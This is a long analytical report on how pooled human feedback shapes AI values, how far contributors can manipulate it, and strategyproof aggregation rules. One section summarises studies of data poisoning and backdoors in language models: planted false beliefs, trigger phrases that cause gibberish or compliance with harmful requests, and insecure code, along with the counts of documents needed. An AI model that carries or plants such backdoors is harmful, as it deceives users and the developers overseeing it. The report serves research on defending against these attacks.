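# How much influence people can have over an AI's values before manipulation pays

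## How people's input shapes an AI's values, and what counts as manipulating it

Developers of AI chatbots rely on other people's input for much of their systems' behaviour. They collect ratings, comparisons, votes or written statements from many people, combine them, and then train the system to follow the result or write the result into its instructions. Any such procedure is a *pooled input process*. A *contributor* is a person, or an account that passes for a person, whose input enters the process. The values at issue are fairly concrete, such as how readily an assistant refuses a risky request, whether it takes sides on politics, and how much it hedges.

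When an AI's values draw on many people's input, a few engineers don't have to impose their own values on everyone else. But if input can change the AI's values, anyone who cares about those values has a reason to distort it, and that reason grows with how much the input can change them. A developer could remove the incentive by ignoring everyone's input, but then the engineers would be imposing their own values again. The practical question is how much influence a process can give a person or group before distorting it becomes worth the effort.

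### Paid labelers

Most pooled input reaches language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate higher. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the main method leading companies use to make their models controllable. In its basic form, it has three steps. First, a labeler sees a prompt with two possible answers and picks the better one. The developer then trains a *reward model*, a second neural network that gives any answer a numerical score, to match the labelers' choices as closely as possible. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

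The usual way to fit the scores is with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point higher.

The method assumes that labelers are all judging the same truth with some error, which is reasonable for arithmetic and much less so for politics. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when labelers really disagree, fitting one score to all of them combines their preferences, much like an election. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the method ranks answers by their *Borda score*, meaning how often an answer beats a randomly drawn rival. The labelers are therefore voters of a kind, and developers have mostly hired them through crowdwork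 platforms and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI.

The last training step can also magnify the effect of the labelers' choices, so someone who can shift a score only slightly may shift the chatbot's behaviour much more. Suppose the untrained chatbot gives two answers equally often, and the labelers' choices put one ahead by a tenth of a point. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, a weak training push (strength 1) turns the even split into roughly 52 to 48, while a push of strength 20 turns it into 88 to 12.

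### Live users

People who use a finished product also help shape the AI's values when they rate answers, complain, or react in public. The company can train on the ratings, or it can read the feedback and rewrite its rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the second method. The Model Spec is the company's written statement of how its models should behave, and OpenAI revises it in light of deployment and public feedback. Unlike labelers, these users are not selected. Anyone with an account can take part, the developer knows little about who they are, and the input keeps arriving for as long as the product runs.

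### Public consultations

A company can also ask the public directly. This became practical with *constitutional AI*, a variant of RLHF in which people write a list of principles (the constitution) and a language model uses them to do much of the comparing that labelers would otherwise do. Whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the AI's values, and ordinary people can read the list and argue about it.

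Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on proposed rules through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and could add rules after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, of which the researchers kept 275 after moderation.

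To choose among these statements, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. The cut-off came out at 0.723, so a statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other failed with a score of 0.475. Even 85% support in both groups falls just short. A bare majority was not enough, and the researchers chose the formula partly to stop a large group from overriding a small one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only half right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

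The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but put more stress on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they followed. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored about the same on language (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%), and people who chatted with both showed little preference between them. The written principles therefore differed much more than the measured behaviour, though the tests did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles.

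OpenAI gave the public a less direct role in the drafting. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a later exercise of about the same size. People in 19 countries each looked at between 5 and 20 prompts on touchy subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not comment on the Spec itself. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and software turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change more fundamental rules.

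OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the 2025 study by publishing about 15,000 criteria, across 986 prompts, that its participants had rated from −10 to +10 or written themselves. In a check with 982 people, most of them returning participants, a given person preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time. The output was a dataset and a way of scoring models, so it is more a means of measuring models than of influencing them.

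Each criterion is weighted in proportion to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant wrote in a criterion, only that participant rated it. A written-in criterion that its author rated +10 therefore has half the weight of one that sixteen people all rated +10. This much individual influence is harmless in a research dataset, but it would matter if a developer trained on the score.

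In the largest exercise so far, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI and about who should govern it. The survey covered a model's values less than any of the other exercises did, and it did not ask respondents to choose principles for Claude. Respondents wanted AI to cure diseases and feared job losses, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The results are pooled input in a loose sense at most, because no stated rule connects the answers to anything Claude does.

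### An example with 100 contributors

As a simplified example, suppose 100 contributors decide how readily an assistant refuses borderline requests. Each picks a number from 0 (never refuse) to 100 (always refuse), and the developer uses the average.

*Responsiveness* is how far and how fast the AI's values move when contributors' genuine views change. If all 100 people become ten points more cautious, the assistant does too at the next update, which is as responsive as a process can be. *Influence* is how much the outcome can change when one contributor or group changes their input and all else stays fixed. A single contributor who switches from 0 to 100 moves the average by one point.

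Neither of the two consultations on model behaviour measured responsiveness in this sense. Huang and colleagues compared the public's list with a company's list, and OpenAI compared a crowd's views with a document. Each consulted one group once, so neither tested whether a change in the public's views would carry through to the model. It would probably carry through only in part, because company staff moderated statements and reviewed amendments.

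### Broad and narrow senses of manipulation

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys how people might tamper with processes that combine a society's values to guide an AI. Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, counts as manipulation any action that alters those combined values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. He sorts manipulations by what they act on: who counts as a member of society (which he calls *standing*), how the process measures each member's values, and how it combines them. He also distinguishes tampering with the design of a process from tampering with one already in use.

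| What the actor changes | At the design stage | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| How values are measured | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How values are combined | Gerrymander | None: Baum treats this as a matter of design |

Milder versions of the entries in the design column are easy to find, because every process has to make these choices. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, which affected whose views counted. They also wrote 21 starter statements, which affected how views were measured, and chose the formula and the cut-off. They give their reasons, and there is no sign that they were steering towards a result. But a designer who wanted a particular result could take the same steps and give equally respectable reasons.

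The rule used to combine people's input can change the outcome even when the input stays the same. Conitzer and colleagues constructed an election with 23 voters and three options in which one standard voting rule elects A, another elects B and a third elects C, all from the same ballots. Anyone who saw the ballots before choosing the rule could have made any of the three options win.

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, "manipulation" has a much narrower meaning. It means a *misreport*, where a contributor gives input that differs from their real view in order to change the outcome. For example, suppose 99 people's answers average 40 and the last person's real view is 70. If that person answers honestly, the overall average is 40.3. If they say 100 instead, it is 40.6, which is closer to what they want. Theorems from the 1970s established that, under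 common conditions, no reasonable voting rule can remove every incentive to misreport.

The narrow sense excludes much that would worry a developer, such as one actor voting through fifty false identities. Baum's sense is too broad for the present purpose, since it includes teaching ethics and writing philosophy papers. He accepts this, and holds that designers must separate good manipulations from bad ones by a standard that the process itself cannot supply. A definition between the two works better here. *Manipulation* is action meant to move the outcome toward what the actor wants, by means that the process is not meant to reward. This includes misreports and false identities but not ordinary argument.

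### Organised but sincere advocacy

The hard case for any definition of manipulation is a campaign whose members mean what they say. Suppose an advocacy group persuades ten of the hundred contributors, so that their real views move from 40 to 70 and the average rises by three points. If the group instead pays ten contributors to write 70 while they still believe 40, the developer receives exactly the same numbers. No rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

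In the narrow sense, only the paid answers are manipulation. Baum's sense also includes open persuasion, though he regards it as something a healthy democracy depends on, "a feature, not a bug". He has reservations about disinformation, propaganda, and the advantage of whoever has the most money to spend.

Whether it is manipulation for a group to organize its supporters seems to depend on what the process is for. If a developer invites anyone to make their case, a group that turns out its supporters is doing what the developer asked. But if the developer wants a representative sample of the public, a group that packs the sample with its own members makes it less representative, even if they are all sincere. Persuading people who are already in the sample is harder to object to, at least if the persuasion is honest.

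### When manipulation pays

Manipulation of any kind is worthwhile to an actor when the amount of change they can cause, multiplied by the value to them of each unit of change, exceeds the combined burden of money, effort and risk of exposure. This condition is crude because it treats twice as much change as exactly twice as valuable, and assumes that the actor knows roughly what the attempt will achieve.

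Similar attempts at manipulation can require very different stakes to be worthwhile. The contributor who wrote 100 instead of 70 moved the result only 0.3 of a point on the refusal scale, but writing one number takes no more effort than writing another, so unless somebody checks, almost any interest in the outcome is enough reason to exaggerate. Paying ten people to do the same would move the result three points, but it costs money, and one of them may reveal the scheme. An actor will do that only if three points are worth a fair amount to them.

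People have probably had little reason to manipulate most systems so far. Baum wrote in 2024 that existing AI systems built on values pooled from many people were mainly research projects with little effect on the world, and that attempts to manipulate them hardly needed a response. He expected more aggressive attempts as the systems became more capable, because people would have more to gain.

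## What influence is, and why a responsive process must give some

Whether manipulation is worthwhile depends first on how much change an actor can cause. Several reasonable ways of measuring that change can give very different results for the same process.

### Three measures of influence

*Maximum influence* is the largest change that one contributor can cause, whatever the other contributors have said. For the average of 100 contributors' answers, each between 0 and 100, it is one point, because switching one answer from 0 to 100 moves the average by that much regardless of the other 99.

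The *chance of being decisive* is the probability that one contributor's input settles the outcome. It applies only when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose the developer replaces the average with a vote between "lenient" and "strict". The developer sets the assistant to 100 if at least 51 of the 100 contributors vote strict, and to 0 otherwise. A single vote changes the outcome only when exactly 50 of the other 99 contributors vote strict.

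How often that happens depends on how the others vote. For example, if they vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the chance is about 8%. It falls to 1.3% if each votes strict with probability 60%, and to roughly 1 in 46,000 if that probability is 70%.

*Typical influence* is the average change that a contributor causes across the situations likely to arise. A voter who switches sides moves the assistant by 100 points when the vote is decisive and by nothing otherwise. On the same assumptions, the average is 8 points when opinion is evenly split.

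| | Average | Vote, others evenly split | Vote, others 70% strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible change | 1 point | 100 points | 100 points |
| Chance of being decisive | Does not apply | 8% | 0.002% |
| Typical effect of a full switch | 1 point | 8 points | 0.002 points |

In a landslide, voting looks far safer than averaging on the typical measure, but a hundred times worse on the maximum. Developers who want a guarantee need the maximum, because it assumes nothing about what the other contributors will do. Someone deciding whether to try manipulation will care more about the other two measures, and about how well they can predict everyone else's input. For example, someone with no reason to interfere in a 70–30 vote might try quite hard to do so if a leaked tally showed 50 to 49.

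The typical figures also depend heavily on assuming that people's opinions are independent. In practice opinions are often correlated, and a developer often can't predict how popular an option will be. If every level of support for "strict" from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance of being decisive is exactly 1 in 100 and the typical influence is one point, the same as under the average.

Actual consultations can mix the two kinds of rule. In the 2023 public consultation, votes moved a statement's score gradually, but a vote could change the constitution only if the statement's score was close to the cut-off.

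### Changing the inputs one at a time

A process that responds to its contributors as a whole must give at least one of them some influence, and there is a simple lower limit on how much.

Suppose all n contributors change their input and the outcome moves by D. Now make the same changes one contributor at a time, in any order, and work out the outcome after each. The n steps lead from the old outcome to the new one, so their sizes must add up to at least D (more, if some steps go backwards). If every step were smaller than D/n, the total would fall short. Hence:

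D ≤ size of step 1 + size of step 2 + … + size of step n ≤ n × the largest step

At least one step therefore moves the outcome by D/n or more. In that step, one contributor changes their input while everyone else's stays fixed, so by definition that contributor has an influence of at least D/n.

In the example, if everyone goes from 0 to 100, so does the average. D is 100 and n is 100, so some contributor must be able to move the outcome by at least one point. Averaging lets each contributor move it by up to one point, and no other rule that covers the full range can have a lower maximum influence.

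The vote covers the same range in a single step. As people switch one at a time from lenient to strict, the first fifty switches have no effect, the fifty-first moves the assistant by 100 points, and the last forty-nine have no effect. If people switch in a random order, each of the hundred is equally likely to be the fifty-first, which is why the chance of being decisive was 1 in 100 when every level of support was equally likely. The median, discussed in the next section, can also jump a long way in one switch.

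The same argument works for groups. If we change the inputs one block of m people at a time, there are n/m blocks, so some block must move the outcome by at least mD/n (or slightly less if m does not divide n evenly). With ten blocks of ten, some group of ten can move the setting by at least 10 points.

The argument uses only the outcome before everyone changed and the outcome after, so it holds whatever formula the rule uses. If the rule involves chance, the argument applies to the average outcome. A developer can reduce the lower limit to zero only by making D zero, which means ignoring everyone.

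If the assistant is only partly responsive, the lower limit falls in proportion. Suppose all 100 people become ten points more cautious and the assistant follows by only two. Then D is 2, and the argument guarantees only a step of at least 0.02 points.

The lower limit also doesn't determine who has the influence. A developer could average the answers of a ten-person panel and ignore the other ninety contributors. Each panellist could then move the setting by ten points, while an attacker among the ninety could not move it. This defends against manipulation by the ninety, but it takes away their say and makes each panellist a much better target for bribery.

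### Why an equal cap cannot favour the public

Limiting everyone's influence seems a natural response. An *influence cap* is a limit on how much one contributor's input can change the outcome. If the cap is c points for each person, then by the step-by-step argument, all n contributors together can move the outcome by at most nc points. Under averaging, m contributors who all push as hard as they can in the same direction move it by mc points.

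The group's power as a fraction of the whole public's is mc/nc, or m/n, and c has dropped out.

Suppose the developer sets a default of 50 and moves the setting all or part of the way from there to the average. If the setting moves all the way, each contributor can shift it by one point, a group of ten by 10, and the public by 100. If it moves half the way, those figures become 0.5, 5 and 50. If it moves a tenth of the way, they are 0.1, 1 and 10. In every case, ten attackers have a tenth of the public's power.

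Lowering the cap can still deter some attackers by making manipulation not worth the money. In the earlier example, paying ten people to write 70 instead of 40 moved the average by three points. At half strength, the same money moves it by only a point and a half. But the assistant will also follow only half as far when the public sincerely changes its mind, so the developer gains security by making the assistant less responsive.

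The ratio m/n also somewhat overstates the public's influence relative to the attackers', since it compares the most each group could do. Honest contributors disagree with each other, so much of their influence cancels out. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the views of 90 honest contributors rise by two points on average, while ten attackers all switch from 50 to 100. At full strength, the honest majority moves the setting by 1.8 points and the attackers move it by 5.

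To do better than m/n, a developer has to treat some contributors differently from others or make taking part more expensive for attackers than for honest people. Both require at least a rough way to tell attackers from honest people.

### How often the vulnerable situation arises

The step-by-step argument shows only that some group could move the outcome in some situation, not that the situation is likely or that the attackers would be that group. A developer can take advantage of this.

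Suppose the assistant becomes strict only if at least 67 of the 100 contributors ask for it, and ten of the hundred are attackers who want it strict. If 20 of the other 90 sincerely agree with them, the total is 30 and the setting doesn't change. If 60 of the others agree, the total is 70 and the ten attackers have moved the setting by the full 100 points. How well the rule protects against attackers therefore depends on how many other contributors agree with them.

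That might be a good tradeoff if close situations are rare, but they tend to come up when the public is changing its mind. If sincere support climbs gradually from 20 people to 80, it passes through the range from 57 to 66, where the ten attackers decide the result. Opinion may jump over that range between updates, but a developer can't count on it. Responsiveness matters less on questions where the public has been steadily on one side for years.

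Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no RLHF system can represent diverse values, remain computationally feasible and resist manipulation all at once. By their account, the computing needed to meet strict targets for representation and robustness across a global population doubles with every added dimension of context. They add that if a developer broadens the pool of labelers, corrupting about 5% of the labels is enough to make robustness collapse.

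This would be an important result, but the support for it is weak. The paper's stated limitations include a lack of empirical validation and worst-case reasoning that may overstate the difficulty. The paper defines representation as accurately estimating how much the population values a given model. For any single model, a random sample of about 10,000 people would do that to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (with 95% confidence), however large the population. The difficulty must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably the number of contexts. The step-by-step argument has a weaker conclusion, but it would hold even with unlimited computing power.

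### One user's votes on a chatbot's answers

When a stated formula such as the average combines people's input, anyone can calculate a contributor's influence. Measuring influence on a neural network requires training the network on the input and seeing what changes. People might naturally guess that 200 dishonest ratings matter much less among a million than among 2,000, because the other ratings dilute them.

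Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single ordinary user could change what a model tells everyone else. The attacker could write prompts and vote answers up or down, but could not write the answers or access the training system. The researchers simulated this feedback rather than attacking a live product. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. A tenth of these carried the attacker's ratings, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

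One attack was meant to make the model believe in an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the change.

If the model had averaged its input, a tenth of the ratings could have moved it by at most ten points, but it moved by 46 to 60. The most likely reason is that the other 1,800 ratings were about other things. The attacker was the only contributor on the subject of this animal, so the relevant m/n was 100%. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that ordinary feedback pulls the model in unrelated directions and does little to cancel a consistent push. When they planted false financial news with 100 dishonest examples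 among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false option 73% of the time, up from 34% with no dishonest examples.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For both the invented animal and the false news, it went back to what it had learned before, even when 40% of 5,000 examples served the attacker. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them dishonest, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended tasks after training on the standard 2,000 examples.

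The researchers' explanation is that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, their result for code may be a better guide to values than their result for the animal, because an assistant already knows how to refuse or grant a request, and training only has to change how often it does each.

There are good reasons not to read too much into these numbers. The attacker had only one user's access but, in the main experiments, supplied a tenth of all the feedback. A company could prevent this by limiting how many ratings it takes from each account. Commercial systems may also have other safeguards that outsiders can't check. The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate up- and down-votes. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that learns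 from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. The paper calls this comparable to the main results, which seems generous.

A later experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also suggests caution about DPO. The researchers corrupted 10% of the preference pairs to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. The trained models' preference for the planted answers carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts.

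### A near-constant number of documents

The largest test of dilution comes from an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of web text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase, and behave normally otherwise.

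Larger models need more text, so the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Yet 250 corrupted documents were enough at every size, and 100 were not enough at any, so dilution did not protect the larger models. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Nobody asked web authors for their views, so they are not contributors to a pooled input process. In *fine-tuning*, a later stage of training, developers shape a model's behaviour with selected examples, which they often get from outside contractors. The study's smaller experiments on fine-tuning are therefore closer to the subject. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters on data that included corrupted examples, designed to make it comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. Raising the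 number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many corrupted ones the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

These results probably have the same explanation as those for the invented animal. Hardly any clean documents contain the trigger phrase, so the model learns almost nothing from them about how to respond to it.

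The figure of 250 belongs to one simple behaviour, though. Anthropic's own account says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, and the study did not test whether the effect survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Follow-up work in 2026 has filled in some of this:

- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complex behaviour that did survive clean later training when 0.1% of the text was corrupt, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents it appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each, and that figure rests on a single training run.
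- The experiments in *SilentCall* (2026) covered 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion parameters. The number of corrupted examples again mattered more than their share, but nothing took hold below 750 examples, even where those made up 49% of the data. The researchers varied the clean data only about fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the 2025 study.

An attacker also has to get documents into the training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that an outsider would need between 100,000 and a million attempts to place 250 of them. They regard this as feasible with automation, while Anthropic argues that access was always the attacker's main difficulty. A process that invites ratings from the public removes much of that difficulty, because it is designed to take input from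 strangers.

Dilution does seem to work for effects spread across everything a model does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when a share ε of their training text was corrupt. The damage grew with that share, roughly as C × ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the data. Halving the share halves the damage if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2. The fitted a varied with the size of the model and the length of training. Every clean document helps a model predict ordinary text, so here clean input does counteract corrupt input.

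How much an assistant hedges is more like ordinary text in this respect, because it affects nearly every conversation and nearly every rating has some bearing on it. What the assistant says about one local election affects very few conversations, so it is more like the trigger phrase. None of these experiments planted a value of the first kind, so we can only infer that large numbers of honest ratings would protect it.

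For the second kind, the relevant comparison is with input on the same topic, not with all input. Suppose a company collects a million ratings, of which 300 concern that election, and a campaign adds 200 more about it. The campaign has supplied only 0.02% of all the ratings, but 40% of those about the election.

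## The incentive to misreport, and what removing it costs

A contributor can have influence over the outcome without having a reason to lie. When the developer averages the answers in the refusal example, someone who wants a stricter assistant than most contributors do can gain by exaggerating. Under another rule, the same person could have far more influence and no reason to exaggerate.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from earlier work in economics for whether a rule is *strategyproof*, meaning that no contributor can ever gain by misreporting. A contributor's *menu* is the set of outcomes they could bring about with everyone else's input held fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when an honest report always gets each contributor their favourite outcome on their menu.

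Suppose 100 people each report a number from 0 to 100, and the result is the average. One person wants 70, and the other 99 reports average 50. This person can move the result anywhere from 49.5 to 50.5, and the width of that range, one point, is their influence. Reporting 70 honestly gives 50.2, but reporting 100 gives 50.5, which is closer to what they want. The average is therefore not strategyproof, because a person can gain by misreporting.

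### The average and the median

The median passes the test under one condition. Suppose there are 99 contributors and the median, which is the 50th answer in order of size, is 50. Someone who wants 70 gains nothing by exaggerating, because their answer is already above the median. Writing 100 instead would leave the median at 50, and writing anything below 50 could only lower it.

The condition is that each person has a single ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. A person's preferences are not single-peaked if they want the assistant to be either fully permissive or fully strict because anything in between is unpredictable. Suppose this person likes 0 best, 100 second and 50 least, while 49 others write 50 and another 49 write 100. The result is 50 if the person honestly writes 0 and 100 if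 they write 100, so they do better by lying.

Even when nobody has a reason to lie, one person can have a very large influence on the median. If 49 people write 20, 49 write 80 and one person is left, that person can set the outcome anywhere from 20 to 80. They do best by answering honestly, but anyone who can identify them has a good reason to bribe them, because changing their answer can move the outcome by up to 60 points instead of about one.

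The median also ignores how far people's answers are from it. If 50 people want 20 and 49 want 80, the median is 20, whereas the average is 49.7. The 49 could all move to 100 without changing the median. A smaller problem arises with an even number of contributors, because many people would average the two middle answers. If two people want 40 and 60, the result is 50, but the second person can raise it to 60 by writing 80. To keep the method strategyproof, the developer must always take the lower of the two middle answers, or always the higher.

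The economist Hervé Moulin described a wider family of such rules in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). The developer chooses some fixed answers in advance, then takes the median of those and the real answers. This can reduce the influence of the person in the middle. For example, if the developer adds 98 fixed answers, evenly spaced between 0 and 100, to the 99 real ones, the person between the two camps can move the outcome only between 49.5 and 50.5, and still has no reason to lie.

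The rule that removes the incentive to misreport responds less than the average does when people's views change. If views are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and everyone becomes ten points stricter, the average rises by ten points, but this rule's outcome rises by only about six.

That loss is smaller than it looks, because the average also stops tracking people's views once they exaggerate. Suppose 60 of 100 contributors want 55 and 40 want 30, so the average of their honest answers is 45. The 40 have reason to write 0. The 60 respond with about 92 each, which brings the average to 55, and nobody can then do better by changing their answer. Adding 99 evenly spaced fixed answers and taking the median also gives 55, but from honest answers, so the developer at least learns what people think.

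### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Most disagreements about an AI's values don't fit on a single line. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved what happens without that restriction. Their theorem has four premises:

- At least three different outcomes can actually occur.
- Contributors may rank the outcomes in any order.
- The contributors' input determines a single outcome, with no element of chance.
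- No contributor can ever gain by misreporting.

If all four hold, the rule is a dictatorship. One fixed contributor always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, whatever everyone else wants.

A rule can avoid dictatorship only by breaking one of the premises. A majority vote between two options breaks the first, and the median relies on breaking the second. Asking for more detailed input, such as ratings instead of rankings, does not help, because Gibbard's proof covers any kind of ballot.

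Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance. Contributors may now have any preferences over the outcomes, and they judge a lottery by its expected value to them. Every strategyproof rule is then a lottery, fixed in advance, over rules in which a single contributor's input decides the outcome and rules in which only two outcomes are ever possible. If there are at least three outcomes and the developer also requires that an outcome everyone ranks first must win, the only strategyproof rule is *random dictatorship*, which draws one contributor with probabilities fixed in advance and chooses that person's favorite outcome.

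Random dictatorship can give everyone an equal chance of deciding the outcome, so it is much fairer than its name suggests. But it never picks a compromise that is everyone's second choice.

### Two labelers and a lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025; since published in the 2026 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference) applies these ideas to labelers who care how the finished model behaves. In the paper's setup, an answer has measurable features, and its value to a labeler is a weighted sum of them. The developer estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons of answers and uses these estimates to train the model.

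The paper's appendix has an example with two labelers and two answers. The paper doesn't name the two features the labelers care about, so this report calls them directness and caution. Labeler 1 cares only about directness and labeler 2 only about caution.

| | Directness | Caution | Value to labeler 1 | Value to labeler 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
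| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the total chooses A. Now labeler 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as they like directness. Their claimed value for A falls to 0 and their claimed value for B stays at 0.75, so the claimed totals are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the method chooses B. Labeler 1 gains 0.25, and labeler 2's value falls from 0.5 to 0. If labeler 2's preferences are slightly different, the same lie also works against a method designed to protect whichever labeler is worst off.

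A single liar can also do much more damage. In a second example, every labeler but one values answer A. Answer B has a little of something the last labeler likes and a lot of a feature nobody cares about. That labeler gets B chosen by falsely claiming to love the feature. The total value falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero, although the liar gains hardly anything.

This second example depends on the liar claiming a much stronger preference than any honest labeler, 99 times as strong when there are 100 labelers. A developer could block the attack by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Scaling would not stop the lie in the two-labeler example, where B would still win by about 0.53 to 0.5.

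### Up to k times worse

Ordinary methods reward lying. A strategyproof method removes that incentive, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, the total value it achieves can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable in the worst case.

The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It gives every possible answer its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then either follow one labeler or always choose between the same two answers.

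Following one labeler and choosing only between two fixed answers both give bad results in some situations. Suppose the first of ten labelers ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. A method that follows the first labeler chooses A, which has a total value of 1 across all the labelers, when B has a total value of almost 10. A method that can only choose between two fixed answers does even worse when every labeler ranks a third answer first.

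Using chance does not help. Suppose the ten labelers have ten different favourites but the same second choice. Picking a labeler at random and using their favourite gives an answer worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is again worth almost 10. A lottery could include rules that choose between two fixed answers, but if there are enough possible compromises, those two answers will almost never include the right one.

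The claim in the paper's abstract that any strategyproof method "must perform k-times worse" than the best policy is too strong, because the theorem is about the worst case. If the labelers broadly agree, following one of them works almost as well as the best policy. The bad cases require labelers who care almost nothing for each other's favourites but have a good compromise available. Disagreements about values may sometimes be like that, since many people on both sides of a political dispute might accept an even-handed answer as their second choice.

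### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method that is *approximately strategyproof*, meaning that a labeler may gain by lying but the possible gain is small and bounded. It relies on the median in place of the average:

1. For each labeler separately, find the feature weights that make their actual choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
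2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the labeler's true weights. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks, to get a collection of possible medians.
4. Score each policy (each way the model could behave) by its value under the least favourable median in the collection.
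5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The median limits what a liar can gain, and the pessimistic scoring in step 4 guards against errors in the estimates.

The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the model can adjust each feature independently, so the achievable combinations of features form a box. The best policy sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. Each feature is therefore decided by a separate majority vote between two options. A labeler who likes caution can only hurt themselves by pretending to dislike it, and gains nothing by overstating how much they like it.

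This is a strong assumption. It excludes the two-labeler example, where a labeler could gain by lying because the only way to get more directness was to give up caution. It also excludes the situations used to prove the k-times result, where choosing one answer means giving up all the others. The assumption seems reasonable for separate topics, such as how readily an assistant refuses medical questions and how readily it refuses political ones, but much less reasonable for helpfulness and caution on the same borderline request.

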